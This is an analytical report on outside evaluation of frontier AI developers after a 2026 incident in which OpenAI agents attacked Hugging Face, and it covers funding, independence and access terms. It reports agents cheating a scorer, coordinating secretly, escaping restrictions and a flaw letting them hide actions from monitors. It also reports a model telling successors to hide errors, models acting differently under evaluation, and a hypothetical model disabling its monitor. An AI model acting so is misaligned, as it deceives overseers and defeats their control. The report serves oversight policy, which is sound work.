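OpenAI published its own technical report on the same day, August 26. The investigators had not seen it beforehand and had no mandate to check it. The two reports agree on the main events, but they cover different periods and give different weight to the agents' motives.

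OpenAI describes the attack as a byproduct of agents trying to solve their tasks, and says the agents suspected that Hugging Face might hold relevant solutions and data. The outside report puts more emphasis on the agents' attempts to cheat the scorer, and describes agents sacrificing their own chances of success to gather information for the group. The accounts are compatible, since OpenAI also discusses the incident as a case of reward hacking, in which a model seeks a high score by means its developer did not intend. But the difference in emphasis affects what a developer should fix, because hiding the answers more carefully would not stop an agent that is trying to manipulate the grading.

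OpenAI's report reveals more about the company's own mistakes because it starts in May. Agents used an improvised message board during training that month, and an internal team noticed some of this activity. On June 27, a security alert led staff to agents that were using such a board during an earlier run of the same hacking test. The on-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop. After agents overloaded an internal system on July 4, OpenAI took it offline and made repairs, then resumed testing on July 7. OpenAI says the leaders responsible for incident response did not yet understand that the agents were communicating or why this mattered. Axios reported these missed signals under the headline *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026).

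The public's knowledge of the worst management failures comes from OpenAI alone. OpenAI was candid in publishing them, but an outsider would have asked why a finding by the on-call staff did not reach the people in charge, and whether similar alerts had also failed to reach them. OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike, among other advisers, to validate key findings. But the METR and Redwood team, which was publishing its own report, was not allowed to assess the company's response.

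The same problem applies to how the agents learned to behave this way. OpenAI discloses that it trained the research model during a period when agents had unintended access to a message board and the internet, so training may have rewarded the behavior that caused the incident. One OpenAI researcher also told the outside team that the company had trained agents to collaborate in certain cases. The team could only report this remark because it could not examine the training.

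### The dismissal of three employees

In early October, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had worked on the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026). Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR.

Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR, but that the company gave no details and put nothing in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post quoted in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believed the real reason was that he had spent months warning that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni said OpenAI had accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organizations,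 and he denied sharing any of its intellectual property. Wang also saw the dismissals as a warning to others who raised concerns or worked closely with outsiders.

OpenAI replied that the three safety researchers it had fired had all broken clear policies on sensitive information, and that it had never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. Its statement, reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, also alleged a breach of trust beyond anything the three had described. OpenAI did not disclose what the breach was. According to thezvi's blog post *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, the *Wall Street Journal* had reported that the alleged misconduct included sharing confidential information with an outside safety organization.

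Outsiders cannot tell from this who is right. The two accounts may describe the same conduct, because an employee whose job is to help an evaluator can break a confidentiality rule by telling the evaluator too much. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in punishing real leaks, and it may have evidence that it cannot publish without exposing the secrets it wants to protect. But if it gave Korbak no details, as he says, his former colleagues cannot learn from his case what they may safely tell METR.

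The immediate danger is that OpenAI staff will say less. CNBC (2026) reported that Balesni wrote that former colleagues were afraid to speak and worried that someone would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. Korbak also feared that OpenAI would use the dismissals as a pretext to pull back from METR. That did not happen, and in November OpenAI announced that it was working with four evaluators, including METR. However, Mother Jones reported that OpenAI can choose which staff some of these evaluators interview.

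### Why an agreement should protect staff

An evaluator needs employees to explain what the records mean and which other records exist. At OpenAI, several researchers told the investigators that the models had been setting up unauthorized message boards since at least May. May was well outside the period the team had come to study, and transcripts from July could not have revealed this earlier activity. OpenAI had by then disclosed some of this history itself, but in another investigation such a remark might be an evaluator's only clue. An employee who expects to lose her job for volunteering information will probably answer only what she is asked. The developer would then have kept its promise to allow interviews, but the evaluator would have learned very little.

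Whistleblower law does not solve this, because it mainly protects reports to the government or within the company. California's Labor Code protects employees who report a suspected violation of the law to a public agency or a superior. The state's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in force since January 2026, further protects employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents at frontier developers. They can report a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk even if their employer has broken no law. But the protected recipients are the state attorney general, federal authorities, and people inside the company with authority over the employee or the problem, which leaves out private evaluators such as METR. The federal Defend Trade Secrets Act has a similar gap, since it protects people who reveal a trade secret in confidence to a government official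 or a lawyer to report a suspected violation of the law.

An employee in Korbak's position might therefore have a stronger claim based on warnings he gave his managers than on anything he told METR. That claim would still depend on whether the warnings described a danger serious enough for the statute to cover and whether they contributed to his dismissal.

The review agreement can fill much of the gap. It could state in writing which subjects staff may discuss, and that honest answers about them will not count as a breach of confidentiality. If a developer wants to discipline an employee over contact with an evaluator, someone outside the employee's chain of command could review the case first. The developer could still dismiss an employee who passes on model weights or unrelated trade secrets. The terms would also protect the developer, since it could point to a rule the employee knew about.

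### Agreeing access before an incident

OpenAI and METR agreed on terms nine days after OpenAI linked its agents to the attack. By the time the investigators arrived, OpenAI had restricted access to the main model and chosen how to collect the records. It had copied the message board on July 20, a day after agents had administrator rights that could have let them alter it. The investigators thought tampering was unlikely but could not rule it out.

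In their paper on embedded assessments, Charnock and colleagues argue that arranging access in advance would speed up the response to an incident, partly because evaluators would already know the developer's systems. They recommend continuous assessment, with targeted investigations after serious incidents, and want evaluators to get any information they request unless the developer gives a specific reason for refusing. A standing agreement could also require the developer to preserve its logs immediately and keep a secured copy of the model for evaluators to test under supervision. It could let the evaluator extend the dates under study if the evidence pointed to an earlier cause, which in OpenAI's case would have brought in the events of May.

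A developer has less reason to accept such terms when nothing has gone wrong. METR seems to have got more than a thousand unredacted transcripts partly because OpenAI had a public crisis to explain. On September 12, less than three weeks after the two reports appeared, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators wider access, but only after Anthropic had made a similar promise. Evaluators may therefore do best to negotiate terms for future incidents while developers are still answering questions about a recent one.

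## Anthropic's agreement with Accenture and the question of who pays

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, made a promise about outside evaluators before Altman made the one that led to OpenAI's November agreements with four evaluators. On September 12, in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) committed Anthropic to giving a team of outside evaluators ongoing access like that of its own employees. Six days later, the company named the consultancy Accenture as its first embedded evaluator and said it would pay for Accenture's work. METR had reviewed Anthropic without payment, so the agreement raised a new question about how far the public should trust an evaluator paid by the company it evaluates.

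### Why Amodei made the pledge

Amodei wanted companies to improve their models more slowly, and he gave two reasons. The first was that AI had been advancing much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were getting better at helping to build their successors. The second was the attack on Hugging Face, which alarmed him. He worried that within 6 to 12 months, a similar but more capable swarm of agents could take over the entire internet through a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and perhaps cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

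A company can falsely claim to be training its models slowly and carefully, and competitors who suspect this have little reason to slow down. Amodei therefore made embedded evaluators the first step of his plan, ahead of coordination between companies and between governments. They would verify that a company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess both its training process and its finished models. Evaluators with the access Amodei described could have examined how OpenAI trained its agents, which the METR and Redwood team had no permission to do. He also said evaluators should be free to publish key findings "without editorial control", according to Reuters' *Behind AI industry’s call for independent reviews*.

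Anthropic made the commitment alone, but Amodei called on governments to require the same of other frontier companies. This is consistent with his argument, since one company's openness does not let anyone check its competitors. Such a requirement would also spare Anthropic the disadvantage of being the only one to show outsiders its faults and secrets.

Amodei cited banking as a precedent, where government supervisors sometimes work alongside a bank's employees. However, a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, objects that Anthropic can revoke any authority that METR, the evaluator Amodei named as an example, has over it. Anthropic later acknowledged that the comparison with banking is imperfect, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic*.

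### What Anthropic and Accenture agreed

According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), the work covers evaluating and red-teaming models, assessing their alignment and testing their safeguards. Accenture's specialist AI business, Faculty, leads the work. Faculty was a British startup with about 400 staff when Accenture agreed to buy it in January 2026, according to Bloomberg's *Accenture Agrees to Buy UK’s Palantir Rival Faculty In AI Push* (2026). Accenture says Faculty has experience testing models for some of the leading AI developers.

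The evaluators are to have access comparable to an employee's. Anthropic expects this to let them watch models develop during training, follow release decisions and talk to staff directly. The company acknowledged that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators may see or how they should report their findings.

The agreement is not exclusive, so Anthropic can bring in other evaluators and Accenture can do similar work for other developers. An evaluator with several clients depends less on each of them and can compare their practices. However, Reuters reported that developers and evaluators were discussing a rule to prevent leaks that would bar evaluators embedded at one company from working at another at the same time. If the rule applied to whole firms and not just individuals, it would remove much of the benefit of having several clients.

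Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. This is an expectation, not a commitment, and the companies describe its purpose differently. Anthropic's announcement refers to building capacity in embedded evaluation. Accenture's press release refers to "AI safety" and, in its subtitle, to "building AI safely", which could include a great deal of ordinary engineering. The companies have not published Accenture's fee, and it is unclear whether the fee counts toward Anthropic's $1 billion. The two figures therefore should not be read as a $2 billion budget for testing Anthropic's models.

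### What Anthropic has disclosed since

In September, Anthropic promised to name more evaluators "in the coming weeks", according to ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture “embedded evaluator” partnership*. It did so on October 15, when it announced that six METR employees had office space, company hardware and roughly the same access to internal systems as its own risk-assessment teams. They had no access to customer data, legally privileged information or the architecture of Anthropic's models, according to a Reuters report carried by Channel NewsAsia. SecureBio was reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, and Anthropic was in early discussions with Hugging Face.

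The October announcement introduced three levels of access. At the lowest, where SecureBio started, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without approval, although Anthropic can require redactions, which they can publicly challenge. METR is at the highest level, with similar publication rights and access close to an employee's. Anthropic described its other partnerships as early-stage, with more limited access and publication rights. Accenture therefore had less access in October than METR, although a month earlier Anthropic had promised it access comparable to an employee's.

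Anthropic also told Reuters that it reserved the right to approve reports from new evaluator firms while they learned how its models work. If this applies to Faculty, Anthropic could block early reports from its first embedded evaluator, despite what Amodei had said about editorial control.

Accenture's start date is also unclear. In November, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators. This was true of METR but may not yet have been true of Accenture.

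### Accenture as evaluator and business partner

Payment is the more obvious conflict of interest, because an evaluator that wants its contract renewed has a reason to avoid offending the company that decides on the renewal. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, points out that Anthropic acknowledged in its announcement that the money should come from elsewhere.

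The companies' other business may matter more. In December 2025 they formed the Accenture Anthropic Business Group, a practice built around Anthropic's Claude models, and planned to train about 30,000 Accenture staff to use them, according to Anthropic (2025). Tens of thousands of Accenture's developers were to use Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. BNN Bloomberg (2025) quoted Amodei calling this "our largest ever deployment". The companies also planned joint products for regulated industries such as finance and health care.

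Suppose Faculty's testers get a virus protocol from Claude by posing as a hospital safety officer, while other Accenture staff are trying to sell a hospital a product based on Claude. A harsh report would hurt Accenture's sales. Marc Warner would have an interest on both sides, because he is Faculty's chief executive and Accenture's chief technology officer. Accenture could reduce the conflict by separating the two teams and having the testers report to someone with no stake in the partnership. Its press release does not describe any such separation.

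Accenture's size reduces the pressure somewhat. Its revenue was about $70 billion in its 2025 financial year, so even if Anthropic paid it $200 million a year, that would be less than 0.3 percent of its revenue. A small evaluator might have to close if it lost its largest client, but losing Anthropic's fees would barely affect Accenture. Losing the partnership, which Accenture had trained 30,000 people to support, would affect it more.

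### The independence letter and Anthropic's defense

On the day Anthropic announced the agreement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter asking that embedded evaluators be "meaningfully independent". AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation* lists the minimum conditions for this independence: frontier AI companies should not own or govern an evaluator, and the evaluator should not have other significant commercial business with them or accept any payment or reward that depends on its findings.

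Accenture appears to fail the condition on other business, which is why Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* drew attention to the joint business group. Nothing suggests that Accenture fails the condition on ownership, and outsiders cannot check for contingent payments without seeing the contract. The conditions allow a developer to pay its evaluator, so Anthropic could have met them by paying a firm with which it did no other business.

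The AI Evaluator Forum, the network that released the letter, had an interest in the outcome. A rule against other commercial business would exclude many large consultancies and leave more of the work to specialists such as Transluce, whose head of governance, according to NPR, chairs the Forum. But the rule has a good justification. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) describes how the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned millions in consulting fees from the energy company Enron while also auditing it, and ignored signs of fraud.

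Anthropic defends funding Accenture directly by saying that the work is important and urgent and that better funding arrangements do not exist yet. It believes the money should eventually come from a shared pool or from governments. In the meantime, it plans to try different arrangements with different evaluators, including some that use their own money, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation*.

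This is a reasonable answer to the objection about payment, because Congress might take years to create a public fund and Amodei was worried about the next 6 to 12 months. But urgency does not explain why Anthropic chose a firm that also has business built on Claude. Anthropic could have given the money to an independent body and let that body choose the evaluator, which would have been a first step toward the pool it says it wants. Under the criteria Anthropic itself published in October, an evaluator should not hold shares in the company it evaluates or depend on it financially or operationally. Accenture has tens of thousands of developers using Claude Code, so it arguably depends on Anthropic operationally.

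### David Sacks's criticism of METR

An evaluator that takes no money from developers can still be too close to them. AFP reported that David Sacks, the former White House AI adviser, was among the critics who doubted that METR was independent, given its links to people who work at Anthropic or have invested in it. METR replies that neither AI companies nor their executives fund it.

That is a good answer to a charge of being in Anthropic's pay, but it does not address personal ties. In a disclosure that Gyges quotes, METR acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it works in a shared research center that hosts some of those employees. Gyges argues that METR would probably have to withdraw from reviewing Anthropic if it had to meet the legal standard for accountants, who generally have a conflict of interest if they have lived with or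 dated the people they audit.

METR's reply also doesn't cover donors who own part of an AI company but aren't among its executives. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) argues that wealthy donors, their foundations and the movement of staff between organizations tie many of the Forum's members to the AI industry. In a second post, *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (2026), he objects that the Forum's standard, AEF-1, lets donors have undisclosed stakes in AI companies. He adds that its check on evaluators' employment misses recent jobs and pending job offers.

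None of this shows that METR has softened a finding to please a donor or a friend. Its reviews of Anthropic in May and November both contained pointed criticism. Still, these ties are harder to deal with than fees, because a developer can stop paying an evaluator more easily than people can end relationships built over years of working and socializing together.

### The Gujarat pollution experiment

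The strongest experimental evidence on paid auditors comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan worked with the state's environmental regulator. Gujarat required certain factories to have private auditors measure their pollution every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor, much as Anthropic chose and pays Accenture.

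The experiment covered 473 plants over two years. The researchers left 240 of them under the existing rules and randomly selected the other 233 for a new system with several changes:

- The researchers assigned auditors to plants at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, high enough to cover the cost of proper measurements.
- Independent technicians returned to a random sample of plants and repeated some of the measurements.
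- In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements more closely earned more.

Under the existing rules, auditors reported that only 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates, the fine dust in smoke, but repeat measurements showed that 59 percent did. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit, which suggests that auditors were choosing convenient numbers and not just measuring badly. Auditors under the new system were 80 percent less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so the improvement did not come only from replacing dishonest auditors with honest ones.

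Plants under the new system also reduced their pollution by 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest amount compared with the variation between plants. The largest reductions came from the worst polluters, which were most at risk from the regulator once auditors began reporting accurately.

### What carries over to AI

In Gujarat, concern for their reputations did not keep auditors honest when the plants they audited could replace them the next year. AI evaluators have the same reason to please their clients, and they may find it easier, because softening a judgment about a model's motives is less blatant than making up a dust reading.

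The researchers made several changes at once, so they could not show what central payment would have achieved without random assignment and repeat measurements. A developer that paid into a common fund but still picked its own evaluator would copy only part of the system that worked.

Repeat measurements are harder to arrange for AI than for chimney smoke. Two competent technicians who measure the same chimney should get similar results, which they can compare with a legal limit. If a second red-teamer gets a virus protocol from a chatbot after the first one failed, she may have found a better trick. Repeating a test with the same prompts on the same version of the chatbot could still catch an evaluator that invented results, but not one that chose easy tests.

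Random assignment also works best with many companies and many auditors, but there are only a handful of frontier developers and few evaluators with the necessary skills. The same evaluator would soon be assigned to the same developer again and might want to stay on good terms with it.

The regulator's power may be the most important difference. Plants in Gujarat could face fines or closure over their pollution, so an accurate report gave them a reason to reduce it. The White House Accord, which Anthropic signed 11 days after announcing the Accenture agreement, carries no penalty for a bad report. Developers also control access in a way the plants did not. METR took no payment for its November assessment, but Anthropic could still redact it.

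### Four ways to pay an evaluator

Having the developer pay is the quickest way to start and can raise the most money. A contract could limit the conflict of interest by fixing the fee for several years and preventing the developer from ending the work early because of what the evaluator finds. This would protect the evaluator during the contract, but it would still have an incentive to please the developer to win the next one.

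Philanthropy lets an evaluator work without the developer's money. METR relies on donations from individuals and foundations and on support from public bodies such as the UK's AI Security Institute, according to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic laisse six experts examiner Claude de l'intérieur, mais impose des limites*. In 2024 METR received about $17 million through the Audacious Project, a group of donors brought together by the organization behind the TED talks, as its share of a $38 million project with the research institute RAND. That share was less than 2 percent of what Anthropic alone expects to invest with Accenture over five years, although the two sums may pay for different kinds of work. Koivula and Tlaie consider philanthropy too unpredictable and too small to support regular assessments of the whole industry. Donors can also have stakes in AI companies, as Bak-Coleman points out,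 so an evaluator would have to disclose its donors' holdings for the public to judge its independence.

Governments can pay evaluators from taxes, either by running an institute or by funding private groups. This removes the developer's financial influence and could bring legal powers that no charity has. It also makes the work depend on politics, as the US institute's small budget and rapid changes of director show.

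A levy or a shared pool would make developers pay without letting them choose their own evaluators. Koivula and Tlaie propose that each company contribute 0.05 percent of its capital spending on general-purpose AI, which they estimated in 2025 would come to $10 million to $50 million for a leading company. An independent nonprofit would run the fund, which would select and pay evaluators and rotate them so that none became too attached to one developer. The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) similarly proposes a central body that would accredit and fund evaluators.

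Of the four, this comes closest to the system that worked in Gujarat. But a voluntary pool would be weak, because a company that disliked its assigned evaluator could stop contributing. Koivula and Tlaie suggest that the Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, could bring together the founding members and provide the first money. That would get the fund started sooner, but it would give the companies under review a say in its early rules. A compulsory levy would avoid both problems. It has a precedent in banking supervision, which Amodei cited. National banks pay fees that fund the US Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises them. Legislators would have to create the levy and give evaluators a right of access, since a developer can still refuse to show its systems to an evaluator it does not pay.

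## OpenAI's November 2026 agreements with four evaluators

On November 16, 2026, OpenAI announced agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, a research lab that studies what happens inside AI models. Staff from all four were to become "embedded assessors" at OpenAI. Transluce accepts no payment for taking part, so the main objection to Anthropic's deal with Accenture does not apply to its agreement. But OpenAI still approves the people Transluce sends, decides what they may see, and can redact what they write.

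### Altman's pledge and an earlier trial

In September, Altman pledged to give independent evaluators "employee-like access" at OpenAI, on the same day that Amodei promised to admit outside evaluators to Anthropic. Charnock and colleagues note that Elon Musk of xAI and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also signaled general support for the idea.

The evaluators wanted extensive access. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026), published two weeks after the pledge, argued that tests of a finished model could not have caught the problems behind the Hugging Face attack, because those arose much earlier in development. It concluded that outsiders need access equivalent to an employee's. In October METR proposed a method for working out the worst things a developer's agents might plausibly do. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment"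 doesn't look independent at all* (2026), METR wrote that evaluators should ideally have the same access to code and infrastructure, including training code, as an employee studying similar questions.

OpenAI had already tested a limited form of this. From July 21 to August 11, alongside the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood Research each sent one researcher to examine the system that monitors OpenAI's internal agents. OpenAI gave them access to internal code, documents and some technical staff, but it escorted them on site and kept the laptops it issued them in the building. The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review* reported that the researchers found several new vulnerabilities. An agent could have used one to hide hundreds of its actions from the monitors. Another might have let OpenAI's Codex programming agents get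 around security restrictions and act with all the permissions of the person using them. OpenAI told the evaluators that it had patched every vulnerability that affected its working safeguards, but they had not verified the fixes.

OpenAI received a 61-page report on this work, and the public received a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information from the summary, and METR and Redwood could not independently disclose what it had redacted. METR and Redwood expected future evaluations to be more transparent, and the November terms allow more transparency.

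### What each evaluator will study

Apollo is sending six people for four months to investigate subversion, meaning attempts by a model to undermine its own alignment or controls, or those of its successors. This concern has some basis in experience. According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI found that GPT-5.6 Sol began leaving instructions during its training that advised future versions to hide errors and unsafe behavior from users.

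OpenAI has asked Apollo to assess four claims: that training did not give models an incentive for subversion, that strong tests do not bring it out, that models have not attempted it during internal use, and that the reasoning behind it would be detectable (reproduced in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*). Each claim addresses a weakness in the others. A model may behave well in a test because it recognized the test, and Apollo's previous work with OpenAI, described in *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026), showed that models behave differently when they are aware of being evaluated. Apollo therefore also has to look at what models did when OpenAI's staff used them for real work. If those records show no subversion, the monitors may have missed it, so Apollo also has to assess whether the reasoning behind it would be detectable.

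METR's main subject is OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run to date. In reinforcement learning, a model practices tasks and training strengthens whatever behavior earns a high score. METR is to look for misbehavior during the run that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed, and would choose its own priorities within the run. It can sample checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved at different stages of training, and read records of what the model did. OpenAI wrote that it intends to conduct this assessment and has preliminarily agreed to a second one, of its monitoring. This wording suggests that parts of METR's agreement were still under negotiation when OpenAI announced it.

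Transluce will judge how well OpenAI's own evaluations for deception, manipulation and reward hacking detect those behaviors. If a model can easily recognize one of these evaluations, a good score on it means little, and every safety claim that relies on that score is weaker than it looks.

Goodfire's researchers, by contrast, will use the company's software to watch training runs and find the causes of unwanted behavior. OpenAI describes its own researchers as the primary audience, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work for OpenAI, and he seems to be right. Helping a developer debug its models is useful for safety, but it is adversarial review only if Goodfire also tries to disprove one of OpenAI's claims. Mowshowitz also cites a report by The Information that OpenAI had considered buying Goodfire for more than $5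 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. A recent takeover target is an odd choice for an independent assessor, although Goodfire's refusal counts somewhat in its favor.

The terms differ a good deal between the four.

| | Apollo Research | METR | Transluce | Goodfire |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Question studied** | Do models try to subvert alignment or controls, and would OpenAI notice? | What misbehavior did OpenAI's tests and monitors miss in its largest reinforcement learning run? A second assessment would cover monitoring. | How well do OpenAI's alignment evaluations catch deception, manipulation and reward hacking? | What do models' internals reveal about problems that arise in training? |
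| **Length** | Four months | Unclear | Six weeks from early December | Unclear |
| **Access** | Selected models and checkpoints, training data and code, monitoring records, approved employees | Checkpoints, records of the model's behavior and monitoring records from one run | A handful of models, including at least one internal-only model; written reasoning; selected evaluations, transcripts and safety documents | "Deep access" to internal models and systems |
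| **Approval of personnel** | OpenAI selects the employees Apollo may speak to; its say over Apollo's own team is unclear | Unclear | OpenAI approves each Transluce staff member | Unclear |
| **Payment** | Unclear | None, under METR's usual policy | None, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace | Unclear |
| **Publication** | Two reports, subject to redaction and to limits on what employees say | Findings, after OpenAI redacts confidential information | One report, subject to redaction, with no results on internal-only models | Some findings, after redaction |

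### Who decides what the evaluators see

ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* quotes OpenAI as offering assessors "some of the same internal resources our researchers use". These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and conversations with the engineers responsible, but assessors get only the resources OpenAI selects.

Apollo's access is limited to the agreed claims and to specific models and periods. Even within those limits, OpenAI can withhold information if providing it is technically infeasible, would create a security risk or would expose intellectual property. OpenAI has agreed not to withhold information merely because it is unfavorable, but Apollo would struggle to enforce that promise. A log that embarrasses the company will often also reveal something about how it trains models, so OpenAI could honestly cite intellectual property as its reason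 for withholding the log and still benefit from avoiding the embarrassment.

The limit on which periods evaluators can examine may do more harm than the grounds for withholding. Like the Hugging Face investigators, Apollo's team could trace a problem back to events outside its agreed dates.

Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a slightly different arrangement. Transluce can ask for more access as it works, and OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce will then publish what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how this affected its conclusions. OpenAI could still refuse to show it the most important evaluation, but readers would learn about the refusal. OpenAI gives up little by accepting these terms, and they are probably quite effective at encouraging it to grant access, since a long list of refusals would look bad.

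OpenAI must also approve each member of Transluce's team before the work starts, and can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. These are fair grounds, but a developer could describe almost any persistent critic as a confidentiality risk, and an evaluator that expects this may not propose that person. OpenAI's protocols also include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. Charnock and colleagues recommend cooling-off periods as one way to stop evaluators from taking secrets to a rival, which would reduce the need to reject people at the start.

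Apollo's contact with employees is the most tightly controlled part of its agreement. Apollo may speak only to people OpenAI has authorized, although it can suggest names. If any other employee approaches Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Such an employee probably has the most to lose, and after the dismissal of three safety researchers in October, someone worried about a model is unlikely to want her employer to know that she has been trying to talk to Apollo.

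### What the public would read about a damaging finding

Suppose Apollo's team discovers in the training records that an unreleased model has learned to disable its own monitor before taking shortcuts, and finds 40 cases. An engineer on the approved list then tells the team that his group saw the same behavior in the spring, and that a manager decided to continue training anyway.

Apollo can publish its conclusion that training gave the model an incentive for subversion. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including the evidence for a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavorable. It would very likely ask Apollo to remove the 40 records, since they reveal how OpenAI trains its models. Apollo could explain that OpenAI had redacted the evidence and how much harder this made the claim to assess, but the public would still have to take the conclusion largely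 on trust.

The engineer's story is harder to publish. Apollo may not publish information based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally attests that it is true or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo might do so by finding the manager's decision in an incident report, if it has access to incident reports from the spring. Otherwise it has to ask OpenAI to confirm that one of its managers knowingly continued a dangerous training run. If OpenAI declines, Apollo can say so and explain how that limits its conclusions, but it cannot tell readers what the engineer said.

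There is a reasonable case for requiring confirmation, because engineers can misremember or repeat rumors about a team they have never worked with, and a published error could harm both the company and the person it concerns. Journalists check such stories too, but they do not normally drop a well-supported story because the company refuses to confirm it, and Apollo may have to. Letting Apollo publish a claim after two employees had separately confirmed it would protect against rumor without letting OpenAI decide whether the claim is published. The METR and Redwood team had more freedom in August, when it could report what several OpenAI researchers said about message boards in May.

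If Transluce made the discovery while testing an internal-only model, it could not publish it, because its agreement prevents it from publishing any results related to such models. OpenAI's board committee would receive the discovery in the full, unredacted findings, but the public report would cover only released models. If those models behaved well, the public report could be fairly reassuring even though the full findings were alarming. Transluce can say publicly whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, so a careful reader might suspect that something was missing.

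Transluce's terms barred it from publishing anything about an unreleased model for as long as OpenAI kept the model in-house. This restriction is the hardest to justify. The worse a model behaves, the more likely OpenAI is to keep it unreleased, so the restriction tends to hide the cases that matter most. Nearly all the agents in the Hugging Face incident ran on an unreleased model, and in the autumn OpenAI shelved an Astra model because it had not reliably stayed within the scope of its tasks. OpenAI may worry that published results would tell competitors how capable its next model is. Letting Transluce publish findings about behavior but not capability scores would address most of that worry.

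OpenAI's protocols also provide for responsible disclosure periods, which presumably give the company time to fix a flaw before an evaluator describes it. Such a delay is sensible for a working method of evading a monitor, but makes less sense for a finding that an attacker could not use, such as the manager's decision.

### The route to the board committee

Transluce and OpenAI have agreed on how to handle disagreements about access, redactions or other conditions. Transluce first takes the matter to its contact at OpenAI. It can then escalate to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the board of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls the company. If that is not enough, Transluce can raise its concerns with the committee directly.

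For example, OpenAI might claim confidentiality and ask Transluce to remove a chart showing that one of OpenAI's deception tests misses half of the deceptive answers. Transluce's contact at OpenAI, who may work with the team that built the test, might refuse to drop the request, and so might an executive with a launch approaching. The committee has no launch to protect, and it can see the unredacted chart, so OpenAI could not easily exaggerate how secret the contents are.

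The committee can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit the release. California and Delaware's attorneys general secured these terms when they allowed OpenAI to restructure in October 2025. This power makes the committee a stronger forum than a safety executive who can only advise. It is also the kind of independent board committee that the White House Accord calls for.

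Still, halting a release does not stop a model that is already in use inside the company, and the four evaluators are mostly studying training and internal use. The committee would have to impose safeguards there instead, which requires more technical judgment than postponing a launch. Transluce's account mentions no deadline for the committee to rule on a dispute and no requirement to publish its answer. If a disagreement about access takes three weeks to reach the committee, half of a six-week pilot is over before the committee considers it. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but still part of OpenAI's structure. It can overrule an executive who wants to hide a finding, but the agreement gives an evaluator that disagrees with the committee no further appeal.

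### How the terms compare with AEF-1 and GovAI's proposals

Transluce's final report will document the conditions of its work using AEF-1, the AI Evaluator Forum's standard, which should make the pilot easier to compare with others. The announced six weeks for Transluce (about 30 working days) and four months for Apollo (more than 80) both exceed the standard's 20 days. Transluce has also refused payment, which fits the conditions in the Forum's September letter on independence. It is harder to tell whether Goodfire meets those conditions, because they depend on commercial ties whose details neither it nor OpenAI has made clear.

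Charnock and colleagues, most of whom work at the research institute GovAI, set a higher standard. They divide the design of an embedded assessment into seven questions: which systems evaluators examine, how they gather information, how long they stay, when they come, what terms protect each side, what they publish, and who hears about serious problems.

The subjects OpenAI chose match much of what they recommend. They want assessments to cover at least the monitoring of internal agents, the security controls and permissions that restrict those agents, and model alignment. Three of the four evaluators will work on alignment, and METR's second assessment is to cover monitoring. None of the four has a stated question focused on the restrictions on agents, although agents escaped those restrictions in July and reached the internet.

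The proposal would give evaluators the same access to information as employees who do similar risk assessments, or as senior alignment researchers, and would require the developer to justify any refusal. OpenAI's agreements reverse this default by giving evaluators what is on an agreed list and requiring them to ask for the rest.

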